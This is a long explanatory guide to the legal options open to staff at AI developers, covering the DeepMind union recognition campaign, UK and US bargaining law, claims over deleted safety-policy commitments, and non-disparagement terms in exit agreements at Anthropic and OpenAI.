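Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, traces the campaign to February 2025, when Google removed its pledge not to build weapons. Two unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union (CWU), were also organising across Google's British workforce for more ordinary reasons. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations and worries about pay and disciplinary procedures. The DeepMind campaign has gone through these steps:

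1. In spring 2026, CWU members at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* dates the vote to April, while the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) puts it in May.
2. On 5 May, the two unions asked Google to recognise them. They gave it 10 working days to agree or to accept mediated talks, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.
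3. On 19 May, Google refused but offered to meet through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. This opened a further 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend (Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026)).
4. The talks produced no agreement. On 12 November, the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the tribunal that decides recognition disputes.
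5. The same day, the organisers emailed all UK staff and urged them to take part in a ballot, which they expect in the coming months.

The ballot was still ahead on 1 December, when Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, published interviews with two of the union's supporters.

John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained to WIRED that Google had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a box-ticking exercise. Google replied that it had acted in good faith from the start.

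The 98% figure covers only people who had already joined the CWU. Google pointed out in May that its staff as a whole had not voted. Without knowing how many members took part, nobody can use the figure to predict the ballot.

Reports also differ on how many people the union would represent. Nolan gives around 1,000, the CWU over 1,000 and Steinhorn 1,200. Most likely, about 1,200 people work in the London office and the application covers the roughly 1,000 in what Bot Mutiny calls "product-focused roles", although Steinhorn treats the whole office as the bargaining unit. Google has to give the CAC a list of everyone in the proposed unit, so the committee will know the exact number. People outside the unit can't vote, and the union would not bargain for them. If the research scientist in the sample case worked at DeepMind, he would need to ask the organisers whether his job counts as product-focused.

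### How a union wins recognition in Britain

An employer can recognise a union voluntarily at any time. If it refuses, the union can seek statutory recognition by following the stages set out in *Statutory Recognition*, the official guidance for applications made since 30 October 2026. The employer must have at least 21 workers, and at least 10% of the proposed bargaining unit must already belong to the union. A panel of three Central Arbitration Committee members normally has 10 working days to decide whether to accept the application.

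The two sides then have 20 working days to agree on the bargaining unit. If they can't, the panel decides within another 10, and its first concern must be whether the unit is compatible with effective management. The union wins recognition without a ballot if more than half the unit are members, unless the panel has a particular reason to hold one, such as credible evidence that many members don't want the union to bargain for them. In all other cases, the workers vote in a secret ballot. If every stage of the DeepMind case took its standard time, with a dispute over the unit and no extensions, voting would end around late February 2027.

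The Employment Rights Act 2025 made this process easier for unions in two steps. The first took effect on 6 April 2026, according to the CAC's notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). A union no longer has to show at the start that most of the unit would probably support recognition, and it can now win a ballot with a simple majority of the votes cast.

The second set of changes took effect on 30 October, 13 days before the DeepMind application. Only people who were in the unit on the day the CAC received the application can now vote, so an employer cannot dilute support by hiring. The union, which previously had to wait for the ballot stage to meet staff, can now do so as soon as the panel accepts the application. It must ask for this access within five working days of acceptance, and the CAC cannot extend the deadline.

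Once the union's application is accepted, neither side may use threats, bribes or undue influence to affect the result. The union no longer has to prove that an unfair practice changed, or was likely to change, how someone voted. The panel can order a new ballot and, in serious or repeated cases, declare the union recognised without one.

On 30 October, unions also gained the right to enter workplaces and recruit. Google has already made an access agreement with a third union, Prospect, which can now hold sessions at Google's King's Cross office and contact staff online (Kelly, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, 2026). Employers must let unions use existing rooms and must not record or attend the meetings (Covington, *UK Employment Rights Act 2025*, 2026). Access does not oblige Google to bargain with Prospect, but staff at another AI company could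 use the same right to invite a union in long before it has enough members to apply for recognition.

A union can withdraw its application without penalty until the panel accepts it. After that, it can't apply again for substantially the same unit for three years, whether it withdraws or loses. Organisers who find they have less support than they thought are therefore better off withdrawing before acceptance.

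### How many votes the union needs

In a unit of 1,200 people, the 10% rule requires 120 union members. Before April, the unions would also have needed evidence, usually a petition, that at least 601 people were likely to favour recognition. In the ballot, they would have needed a majority of the votes and the support of 40% of the whole unit, or 480 people.

| Votes cast, out of 1,200 | Yes votes needed before April 2026 | Yes votes needed now |
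|---|---|---|
| 400 (33%) | 480, so the union could not win | 201 |
| 600 (50%) | 480 | 301 |
| 900 (75%) | 480 | 451 |
| 1,118 (93%) | 560 | 560 |

Under the old rule, an employee who did not vote made it harder for the union to win. The change makes no difference when turnout is 80% or higher, because a majority of the votes is then more than 480 anyway.

Turnout in recognition votes can be high. In November 2026, 93.2% of about 1,544 British staff at the games company Rockstar voted on recognition, and 75.3% of those who voted opposed it (LBC's *GTA developer Rockstar’s UK staff vote against union recognition deal*). Roughly 355 voted in favour, too few for the union to win even under the new threshold.

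A union could also win recognition at DeepMind with votes from 201 workers, about 17% of the bargaining unit. Google would then have to bargain, but might feel little pressure from the union. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, questions how effective recognition will be where few workers are members. The organisers told Steinhorn they hope more than half the office will vote.

Most unions that apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) for recognition never face a ballot. The CAC's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) records 76 new applications, 11 ballots, 16 cases of recognition without a ballot and 19 voluntary agreements. According to Osborne Clarke, the average bargaining unit in the previous year had 93 workers, so DeepMind's would be more than ten times as large.

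### What the staff want and what Google must discuss

The DeepMind campaign has four main demands, which Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* sets out:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military
- the return of the deleted pledge on weapons and surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds.

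Statutory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays, so even if Google lost the ballot, it could still keep other subjects out of bargaining. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that business strategy and corporate governance are understood to fall outside bargaining. The organisers told Steinhorn that DeepMind now argues they could not negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on. DeepMind is correct that the law would not compel it to negotiate over these. Even on pay, Google would have to follow a bargaining procedure but would not have to reach an agreement.

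The union could try to bring the policy into bargaining through a pay claim. For example, it might ask for a lump sum for anyone who resigns within three months of a weakened policy taking effect. Google would probably dispute that this was a claim about pay.

Recognition brings some rights beyond bargaining. A recognised union can ask for information it needs in negotiations and can insist on consultation over large-scale redundancies (Lewis Silkin, 2026). It can also request consultation on health and safety, which could cover dangers to staff but not the danger a model poses to the public.

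### What a voluntary agreement could add

Google and the unions can agree at almost any point before the ballot to bargain over anything they like. British legislation on collective agreements lists suitable subjects besides pay, including the allocation of work, discipline and arrangements for consultation. A right to refuse military projects concerns the allocation of work, and a promise to show the union a draft policy before the board votes on it would be an arrangement for consultation. In the sample case, such a promise would have given the scientist in London a chance to object before the company deleted its commitment.

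Under the CAC's rules, an existing agreement normally blocks a new application for statutory recognition, but not if it is with the same union and leaves out pay, hours or holidays. The unions could therefore accept a deal on ethics alone and still apply for compulsory bargaining over pay, hours and holidays.

Enforcing a wide agreement is harder. British law presumes that an agreement between a union and an employer is not a binding contract unless it is in writing and states that it is binding. Individual staff can enforce its terms only if they become part of their own contracts. A company could therefore sign a promise to consult on its safety policy and later break it without facing a claim in court. The union should ask for a sentence that makes the promise binding.

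Google has little legal reason to offer any of this, but it has practical reasons. Steinhorn reports that losing researchers is a major worry for DeepMind's human resources team. A researcher told Nolan that staff wanted a seat in the ethics review, a say in deployment decisions or even a seat on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The seat in the ethics review is the most realistic of these, because Google could grant it without giving up the final decision.

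### What a "research strike" would require

Organisers have suggested a research strike, in which staff would come to work but avoid work likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini. One employee told The National that they would raise their concerns in negotiations first and consider direct action if Google ignored them. A union does not need recognition to call a strike, since only its own members vote on it.

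British law protects a union that organises industrial action only if the action is about a trade dispute. The dispute must relate wholly or mainly to matters such as terms of employment, working conditions, discipline or the allocation of work. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union threatened to stop the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal blocked the action because it was not about a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested the court might have decided differently if the union had first asked for a contract term letting its members refuse such broadcasts.

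That suggestion closely fits the DeepMind demands. A strike for a right to refuse military work has a good chance of qualifying, while a strike to make Google cancel a Pentagon contract probably wouldn't qualify. But in *Universe Tankships* (1982), a judge in the House of Lords warned that a union can't turn a dispute unrelated to employment terms into a trade dispute just by demanding that employment contracts include a term about it. The union would therefore need to show that its members genuinely object to tasks they have or will soon have.

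The union must also hold a postal ballot of the members it wants to take industrial action and give the employer 10 days' notice, down from 14 before February 2026. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* explains that unions used to need a turnout of at least 50% as well as a majority of the votes. The 2025 Act provides for the repeal of the turnout rule, but organisers should check that the repeal is in force or make sure that more than half their members vote.

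Employees who join a lawful strike now have protection from unfair dismissal however long it lasts. Previously, this protection could run out after 12 weeks (*Trade union requirements*). Their pay isn't protected, and an employer can refuse to accept partial work and pay nothing. Staff who kept up their other duties during a research strike could therefore lose a full day's wages for each day of it. Staff who start a slowdown without the union's backing risk more, because they generally can't claim unfair dismissal.

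In April, after Google announced its Pentagon contract, Liguori used sick leave and holiday to stop working, in what she called a personal sick-out. She resigned in October and now thinks staff should have gone on strike this year (HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*). Holiday is the safer way to do this alone, because an employer can discipline someone who takes sick leave without being ill. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies could not withstand a strike because their models need continuous work. But a research strike would take effect slowly, because customers would notice nothing at first and it would hurt Google only once Gemini began to fall behind its rivals.

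### Bargaining in the United States

The engineer in San Francisco would use a different process. A US union can ask the NLRB for an election once 30% of the proposed unit have signed in support, and it wins with a majority of the votes cast. The employer must then bargain in good faith over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". These mandatory subjects cover much more than Britain's three compulsory ones. The two sides may also discuss other lawful matters, called permissive subjects, but neither can insist on them.

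Whether a policy is a mandatory or permissive subject of bargaining determines whether a company can revise it unilaterally. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), the Supreme Court held that an employer broke the law by changing sick leave and pay rises while it was still negotiating over them, even without proof of bad faith. An employer must normally bargain to agreement or genuine deadlock before it changes a mandatory subject, but it can change a permissive one whenever it likes.

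Two later cases limit which subjects employers must bargain over. In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer had replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor's staff, who did the same job in the same plant. The Supreme Court said the manufacturer should have bargained first. But Justice Potter Stewart wrote separately that employers need not bargain over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as how to invest their capital.

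The Court took up his reasoning in *First National Maintenance* (1981). A cleaning company had ended an unprofitable contract with a nursing home and dismissed its employees there. The Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on the workers, such as severance pay, but not over the decision to end the contract. It also gave product design as an example of a decision that affects employment too indirectly to require bargaining. When a decision about the scope of the business directly eliminates jobs, the employer has to bargain only if the benefit of bargaining to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business.

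### Which parts of a safety policy are working conditions?

No US court or NLRB decision has settled how these rules apply to an AI developer's safety policy. Deleting the commitment in the sample case looks most like a decision about product design. A union would have a better claim to bargain over the parts of a policy that regulate what staff do.

| Part of the policy | Would a US employer have to bargain? |
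|---|---|
| Stopping training or holding back a release | Probably not, except over effects on staff such as layoffs |
| Outside review of the company's tests | Probably not |
| Protection for staff who handle pathogens or face security threats | Probably yes, as workplace safety |
| Refusing an assignment, and the penalty for refusing | Probably yes |
| Channels for raising concerns, and protection from retaliation | Probably yes |
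| Which staff may read unredacted Risk Reports | Unclear |

The closest precedent is *Peerless Publications* (1987), a case about a newspaper's ethics code. The NLRB presumed that a publisher had to bargain over conduct rules if it could punish staff for breaking them. A publisher could avoid bargaining only if the rules protected the core purpose of the business and were narrowly drawn. By that reasoning, an AI company would have to bargain over many of the duties its policy places on engineers. The case does not support a duty to bargain over promises the company makes about its own conduct.

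Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite contained both kinds of change. If its staff had had a recognised union, the company would probably still not have had to bargain before deleting its commitment to pause training. Unilaterally dropping the promised pathways for staff to raise issues with the policy would have been riskier under *Katz*, though Anthropic could have answered that only the published wording had changed and the pathways still existed.

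A company may also agree to put a permissive subject in a union contract, for example by promising not to weaken its safety policy for two years. If it broke that promise, the NLRB could not treat the breach as an unlawful change, because the Supreme Court held in *Pittsburgh Plate Glass* (1971) that only changes to mandatory subjects qualify. The union would have to go to arbitration or sue for breach of contract. US courts, unlike British ones, routinely enforce union contracts, so such a promise could be worth having.

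### The Alphabet Workers Union

Google's US staff can already join the Alphabet Workers Union, which started in 2021 and admits both employees and contract workers. Google does not recognise the union as their representative, so the company has no duty to bargain with it over anything, and members cannot rely on *Katz*. The union can still campaign and help members bring cases, as it did for Tuesday Carne.

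Unions may find it easier to build a majority around job security. In July 2026, union leaders gave Google's chief executive a petition from 4,500 workers asking for protection from layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). More than four times as many people signed it as signed the letter against the Pentagon deal. Staff who care mainly about a safety policy could join a campaign about jobs and raise the policy once the union has members, but colleagues who joined over layoffs may not want to use the union's leverage on it.

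Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7% of US workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10% elsewhere. One of the DeepMind employees she interviewed believes that some people at Anthropic are interested in organising, partly over how the company distributes power.

### Works councils and the right to consultation

British staff who can't win a recognition ballot have a weaker option, the Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations. A company with at least 50 employees must negotiate arrangements to inform and consult them if at least 2% of them, and no fewer than 15 people, ask for it. In a company of 1,200, that takes 24 people. If the talks fail, default rules require the company to consult staff on decisions likely to cause substantial changes in how they work or in their contracts.

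An evaluation team could argue that deleting a safeguard changes its work in this way. The company would have to hear the objection and reply, but it would keep the final decision. Staff rarely take such cases to the CAC, which received seven in 2025/26. A company that already has a staff forum, as Google does in Britain, may also be able to ask employees to vote on whether they want new arrangements.

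In the European Union, staff can request a European works council if their company has at least 1,000 employees across the participating countries, including at least 150 in each of two of them. The company must then inform and consult the council on matters that affect staff in more than one country. A safety policy usually applies across the whole company, but the council would have to show that a revision affects employees, and it has no veto. Since Brexit, staff in Britain can't use UK law to set up a new European works council, though a company can agree to include them in one. National works councils can have more power. German ones can block some workplace rules, but not a decision to train a particular model.

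### Why managers and some staff oppose the union

Direct dialogue between managers and employees can be quicker than formal bargaining, and an expert with a technical objection may do better talking to the person who wrote the policy than to a union negotiator. Rockstar's managers argued for direct dialogue before and after their staff voted. Google also says it values direct dialogue with its employees, but such dialogue did not stop it from signing the Pentagon deal.

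Managers have a better argument about who should decide, because a safety policy or a military contract affects the whole company and many people outside it. About 1,000 workers in one London office have no obvious right to settle such matters for Google's other employees, its shareholders or the governments that buy its technology. This objection applies to the demand to end military contracts, but much less to the demand for a right to refuse work, since each employee would decide only for herself.

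Google also says it has listened to staff who oppose the union. Some may support defence work or object to the campaign's stance on Israel. A recognised union would bargain for them too, even if they had voted no. Others may already be well paid and see no need for a union that can compel talks only on pay and holidays. Unite answers questions for Google staff about whether that scope is too limiting, whether they would have to strike and whether they could still take problems to their own manager.

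An employee whose main concern is catastrophic risk has another reason to hesitate. A union acts for its members, and staff do not always use their power in favour of caution, as the OpenAI staff letter of 2023 showed. None of the four demands at DeepMind mentions the danger thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework. An employee who wants the union to bargain over those thresholds should ask the organisers to adopt that demand before the ballot, while the organisers still need her vote.

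## Whether courts will treat a published safety policy as a promise to staff

An employee without a union might still argue that the old policy was a promise to her and that the company broke it. She will probably lose if her only complaint is that the company rewrote the policy. She has a better case if someone knowingly misled her about the policy when recruiting her.

### Could the policy be part of her contract?

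California courts sometimes find contract terms in an employer's written policies, even if nobody signed them. The California Supreme Court addressed this in *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000). Guz had worked for Bechtel, an engineering company, for more than 20 years when it closed his unit and let him go. He said the company had implicitly agreed to dismiss him only for good cause. The court held that long service, pay rises and good reviews did not by themselves create such an agreement. But a jury could find that Bechtel's written personnel policies had become part of his contract, because an employer that issues formal policies may well intend staff to rely on them.

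Bechtel had also told its staff that they had no agreements guaranteeing continuous service. The court said a disclaimer like this counts against the employee but is not decisive. But an implied promise of job security cannot override a clear at-will clause that the employee has signed, as the employee conceded in the California Supreme Court case *Dore v. Arnold Worldwide*.

Guz still lost his argument about the closure because Bechtel's policies set rules for choosing whom to lay off but did not limit the company's freedom to close a unit. The court also refused to use the general duty of good faith to add protections the two sides had never agreed to. So even an employee who proves that a policy is contractual gets only what its wording provides.

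The engineer in San Francisco is helped by the fact that a safety policy is formal, detailed and well known to staff. However, the company addresses the policy to the public, and a commitment to stop training is about models, not the treatment of employees. A court could more easily enforce the parts that resemble personnel rules, such as Anthropic's promise to protect people who report noncompliance. The model rater has a further problem because her contract is with the staffing firm, not the developer.

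### Asmus v. Pacific Bell

Even if the commitment was part of the engineer's contract, the company could probably withdraw it. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). In 1986 Pacific Bell, a telephone company, promised to retrain and reassign managers whose jobs disappeared, and to maintain this policy "so long as" no change materially affected its business plan. It warned managers in January 1990 that the policy might not last, and in October 1991 it announced that it would end the policy the following April to gain more flexibility to compete. It offered better pensions to managers who stayed.

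Sixty former managers sued in federal court. Fifty-two had signed away their claims, and the trial judge ruled for the other eight. The appeals court then asked California's highest court whether an employer could end such a policy before the condition it had set occurred.

The court held, by four votes to three, that an employer may end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, on reasonable notice, and without interfering with vested benefits (those already earned, such as pensions). The majority reasoned that staff had accepted the original promise by continuing to work, and accepted its replacement in the same way. In its view, the original promise still had value because Pacific Bell had to keep it while it was in force. The majority also thought the policy had no definite duration, because a material change to the business plan was too hard to measure.

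Chief Justice George dissented. Pacific Bell had called the condition "a specific economic standard" and conceded that the condition had not occurred. It had also assured managers that the condition was not an "easy out". George objected that an employer could now retain staff with a promise when workers were scarce, then drop the promise when those staff most needed it. In his view, Pacific Bell could have changed the terms for new recruits and offered existing managers something in return for their consent.

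Staff at an AI developer could make a similar complaint about a commitment that the company published when the danger was distant and deleted as the danger came closer. The company could reply that it would publish fewer safeguards if each one became a lasting promise to every employee. Courts in other states disagree about whether an employer can change a contractual policy without its employees' consent. Most that have considered the question side with the Asmus majority, but Arizona's highest court held in 1999 that the employer needs consent, and that staying at work does not count as consent.

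### Applying Asmus to the sample case

The developer's policy has no end date. Its danger threshold may be easier to measure than the state of Pacific Bell's business plan, but the threshold determines when the company must stop training, not how long it must keep the policy. The engineer would have a better argument if the company had promised to keep the commitment until a specific event, such as the start of a law requiring the same safeguards.

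The court did not say how long a reasonable time must be. Pacific Bell kept its policy for about six years, and Anthropic kept its commitment to pause for almost two and a half years. A court might well accept the shorter period in an industry that changes so fast. It would probably be less sympathetic to a company that dropped a commitment a few weeks after using it to recruit people.

The developer's case is weakest on notice. Pacific Bell gave its managers more than five months' notice, after a much earlier warning, while the developer's new text took effect the day it was published. The developer could answer that staff had already seen drafts, as many at Anthropic had before the February 2026 rewrite. If a court found the notice too short, it would probably extend the old commitment by only weeks or months. If no model crossed the threshold in that time, the developer would not have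 broken the commitment.

The deletion takes away no pay or pension that anyone has earned, so it does not affect vested benefits. The majority in Asmus noted that no court had treated even a job security policy as a vested benefit for private employees.

The engineer would have a stronger claim if a model had crossed the threshold a week before the deletion and training had continued. If the policy was part of her contract, the company had to follow it while it was in force, so training during that week was a breach. She would still have to show that the breach caused her a loss.

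HR Daily Advisor, a publication for employers, expects the reasoning in Asmus to apply to other policies, such as those on severance, discipline and leave. A safety commitment is less like the policy in Asmus than these are, and a court might decide that it was never a promise to staff. The Asmus majority also said that a promise is not enforceable if the employer has an unqualified right to change it, but can be if requirements of fairness and notice limit that right. Karnofsky's account of the year it took to revise Anthropic's policy could therefore help an employee argue that the company was not free to change it at will.

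### Relying on a promise without a contract

Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court can enforce a clear promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. In *Toscano v. Greene Music* (2004), a man resigned from his job because another company had promised to hire him, but it never did. A California appeal court held that he could recover the future wages he would have earned at his old job.

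An engineer who turned down a rival's offer because of the company's safety commitment could make a similar argument. But unlike Toscano, she got the job. She would also have to explain why it was reasonable to rely on a commitment that the company had openly reserved the right to change.

A recent case about customers suggests how a court might treat that right. Google had promised some users a free version of Google Apps, but its contracts let it end the service "at any time and for any reason". Cooley's *Google Secures Summary Judgment in Apps Class Action* (2026) reports that the judge rejected both the customers' claim for breach of contract and their claim that Google had acted unfairly because of this clause.

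### False promises during recruitment

A right to amend the policy is a weaker defence to promissory fraud, because the employee does not have to prove that the promise was enforceable. She must show that the company made a promise it did not intend to keep, that it meant her to rely on it, and that she justifiably relied on it and suffered harm.

The California Supreme Court allowed such a claim to go ahead in *Lazar v. Superior Court (Rykoff-Sexton, Inc.)* (1996). There had been no trial, so the court had to assume that Andrew Lazar's allegations were true. Lazar was president of his family's restaurant equipment company in New York. According to his complaint, Rykoff-Sexton recruited him to Los Angeles by promising job security and large pay rises. When he asked for a written contract, the company told him "our word is our bond". He alleged that it was secretly planning a merger that would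 eliminate his job, and that it dismissed him two years after he moved.

The court distinguished Lazar's case from one in which an employer lies to an employee to dismiss him. An employer can dismiss people without lying, but Rykoff had no power to make Lazar leave New York. Lazar could seek damages for the cost of moving his family and for the income and security he had given up, as well as punitive damages. In *Helmer v. Bingham Toyota Isuzu*, a California appeal court later confirmed that employees who leave secure work because of such a fraud can recover future lost income.

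An at-will clause does not necessarily defeat this kind of claim. Proskauer's *Blitz v. Fluor Enterprises, Inc* (2004) describes how an appeal court let an at-will employee pursue claims that the employer had committed fraud and violated section 970 of the Labor Code. That section forbids employers from persuading people to move for work by knowingly misrepresenting the kind of work, among other things. An engineer who moved to San Francisco might argue that building models under a commitment to stop is a different kind of work from building them without one, but this would stretch the section's wording.

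### What evidence would decide the claim?

Under the rule applied in Lazar, an employee who sues a company for fraud must name the people who made the false statements and state their authority to speak, whom they told, what they said and when they said it.

The public argument about Anthropic's rewrite has produced little evidence of a promise to staff. In the comments on *responsible scaling policy v3*, a critic who raised career decisions argued that people had expected adjustments to the safeguards, not the removal of the commitment to pause. Karnofsky replied that he had mostly seen people cite a single comment by Hubinger and could not recall coming across such a promise first-hand, though he had been at Anthropic for only about a year.

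In the same comments, Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him that the company aimed to protect its models from state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not. He told them this level of security was unachievable, and they dismissed his doubts. His testimony might help to show what staff were saying at the time, but it also suggests that they believed what they said, and a sincere promise that turns out to be unrealistic is not fraud. Habryka also accepts that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy.

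The date someone was recruited could matter. If a manager told a candidate that a commitment was permanent, knowing that the company had decided to drop it, the case would resemble Lazar's. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, but a proposal under discussion is not yet a decision, and the version Anthropic published that May still contained the commitment. Nothing in the public exchange shows that anyone at Anthropic misled a candidate in this way.

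| What the employee must show | Evidence that helps | Evidence that hurts |
|---|---|---|
| A definite promise | An email from a hiring manager saying the company will not remove the commitment | A general remark that the company takes safety seriously |
| No intention to keep it | Messages showing that the manager knew the company had decided to remove it | Signs that the manager believed the promise |
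| Reliance | A letter turning down a rival and giving the commitment as the reason | Messages showing that she chose the job for its pay |
| Loss | A better-paid offer she refused, or the cost of moving | Shares now worth more than the rival's whole offer |

Anyone who may want to bring such a claim should keep her recruitment emails, where company rules allow, and write down what people told her while she still remembers it. California generally allows three years to sue after discovering a fraud, but only two to sue over a spoken promise.

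### The position in Britain

A policy becomes part of a British employee's contract if the contract incorporates it, or if the policy's wording and context show that the employer meant to be bound. Courts are more willing to enforce a clear benefit to employees than a description of how the company will run its business. In *Keeley v Fosroc* (2006), the Court of Appeal enforced a promise of extra redundancy pay in a staff handbook, partly because the handbook used the word "entitled". A commitment to stop training gives the scientist in London no comparable benefit, so it is probably not part of his contract.

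If it were, he would be in a stronger position than the engineer. A British employer normally needs an employee's agreement to change a contractual term, unless the contract clearly gives it the power to make changes alone. In *Bateman v Asda* (2010), Asda successfully relied on such a power in its handbook to move staff to a new pay system. Staying at work can count as agreement, but judges are reluctant to infer it when a change has no immediate effect on the employee. The deletion in the sample case has no such effect, but he should still object in writing as soon as he learns of it.

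He could also resign and claim constructive dismissal, arguing that the employer's serious breach of contract entitled him to leave. If the policy is not contractual, he could still rely on the implied duty that every employer has not to destroy or seriously damage its employees' trust without reasonable and proper cause. In *Malik v BCCI* (1997), the House of Lords accepted that a bank could breach this duty by running a corrupt business, even though its wrongdoing was not aimed at the staff who sued.

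By analogy, a company that lied to staff about its safeguards might breach the duty. A company that openly changed its policy could cite competition as a reasonable cause, so a properly approved revision would rarely justify a claim. The scientist would also have to resign promptly and lose his salary before knowing whether he would win. With one year's service he could sue for notice pay, but he could claim ordinary unfair dismissal only if he left in 2027 or later, when the required service falls from two years to six months.

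English law does not let an employee sue on promissory estoppel alone. They could sue for misrepresentation if a recruiter lied about what the company intended to do.

### Obstacles in both countries

A company that calls its policy a "living document" can argue that nobody could reasonably expect the text to stay the same. An employee could reply as Anthropic's critic did, and her reply would be more persuasive if a senior person had told her to expect only small changes. Companies can weaken that reply with a disclaimer that the policy creates no rights for staff, or with a clause in the employment contract saying that the contract is the whole agreement.

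Many US employers also require staff to agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that these agreements can bar employees from bringing claims as a group. Each employee would then have to prove her case separately, often in confidence, and one employee's win would not bind the company in the next case. British employers generally cannot use an arbitration clause to keep unfair dismissal claims out of the employment tribunal.

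An engineer who proves that her company broke a promise by deleting a safeguard might still receive almost nothing. Contract law compensates her only for her own losses, which may be the hardest part of her case to prove. If the deletion makes a catastrophe more likely, she shares that risk with everyone else. Her salary has not changed, and her shares may even have risen because the company dropped an expensive commitment. A court is also unlikely to order the company to restore the safeguard, because judges are reluctant to supervise how a business operates.

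### Has anyone sued an AI developer over this?

No employee is widely known to have sued an AI developer for rewriting its safety policy, though a confidential arbitration could have gone unnoticed. The closest known case concerns Google's old motto, "don't be evil", which was part of its code of conduct. In November 2021, three of the software engineers Google had dismissed two years earlier sued it in California for breach of contract. They argued that the code obliged them to speak up if they saw Google breaking the pledge, and that Google dismissed them for doing so (Insurance Journal, 2021). Google accused them of breaking its data security rules, and they replied that the information they used was available to all employees (ABA Journal, *Google violated its 'don’t be evil' code*).

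Their lawyer, Laurie Burgess, argued that the motto must mean something if Google could dismiss people for ignoring it. WHYY's *Ex-Google workers sue company, saying it betrayed ‘Don’t Be Evil’ motto* quotes her as saying it was "not so 'out there' as to be unenforceable". No court appears to have published a ruling on her argument.

Someone dismissed for reporting a breach could use the Google engineers' argument if her company's safety policy required her to report it. The argument would be much less useful to the engineer in the sample case, who wants the company to restore a sentence it deleted, because the Google engineers were not challenging a change to the code.

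## Contract terms that silence staff and terms that would give them a say

Courts will seldom treat a published policy as a promise to staff, so an engineer in San Francisco who objects to a deletion from her company's safety policy has to look at the agreements she signed. Those agreements may stop her from criticising the deletion in public. With enough bargaining power, she could also negotiate terms that give her notice of any future deletion, or a payment if she resigns over one.

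### How to find the restrictions

The relevant terms are often spread over several documents. An employee should collect her employment contract, any separate confidentiality agreement and the rules of the share scheme. When she leaves, the company may also offer an exit agreement, which usually pays her something for giving up legal claims. She can then check for four kinds of term:

- A confidentiality clause stops her from revealing company information. If it covers everything she learns at work, it may include the company's reasons for changing its safety policy.
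- A non-disparagement clause stops her from criticising the company, even if she uses only public information. She should check how long it lasts and whether it exempts safety concerns.
- A secrecy clause stops her from telling anyone what she signed, so outsiders may mistake her silence for approval.
- An equity condition lets the company cancel her shares, buy them back or stop her from selling them.

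*Neel Nanda's Shortform* quotes the agreement that Nanda, an AI researcher, signed on leaving Anthropic in mid-2022. Each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, so a disparaging remark could break the agreement even if it was true. The agreement exempted protected disclosures and reports to the police or regulators. It also required both sides to keep its existence secret.

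Nanda received a cash payment for signing and had no equity to lose. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer to advise him, which he thinks was unusual and to its credit. He now believes he undervalued his freedom to speak and never seriously considered leaving without signing. Anthropic released him from both clauses when he later asked, and anyone bound by a similar agreement can make the same request.

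### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. A letter told them to sign a release of claims within 60 days or lose their vested equity, and the release included a non-disparagement clause with no end date. OpenAI employees often receive most of their pay as equity, and they regard it as theirs once it has vested.

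In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave former employees only seven days to sign. When one asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". After another former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign the first version, OpenAI told him he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional events at which a private company's staff can sell their shares. He would have kept his shares but would have had no practical way to sell them.

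Most people signed the agreement. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) that Kokotajlo was the first to refuse, and that the agreement's secrecy clause had kept the practice hidden until then. Kokotajlo expected to lose his equity, although OpenAI says it never took vested equity from anyone.

Altman apologised the day after the first Vox article and said he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff it dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier. But Vox found Kwon's signature on a letter containing the threat, and Altman's on the 2023 incorporation documents of the company that holds OpenAI's equity. Those documents let OpenAI cancel the vested equity of anyone it dismissed and choose who could take part in tender offers.

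On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not. According to NBC Los Angeles, it also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and to release former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company had released most former employees from the clauses.

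The exception for mutual clauses could matter a great deal, because a company can make a clause mutual by promising not to criticise the employee, a promise that restricts it very little. Nanda's agreement with Anthropic was mutual, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said the company will keep honouring agreements of that kind. He also said that Anthropic never tied non-disparagement to vested equity and that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to disclose it.

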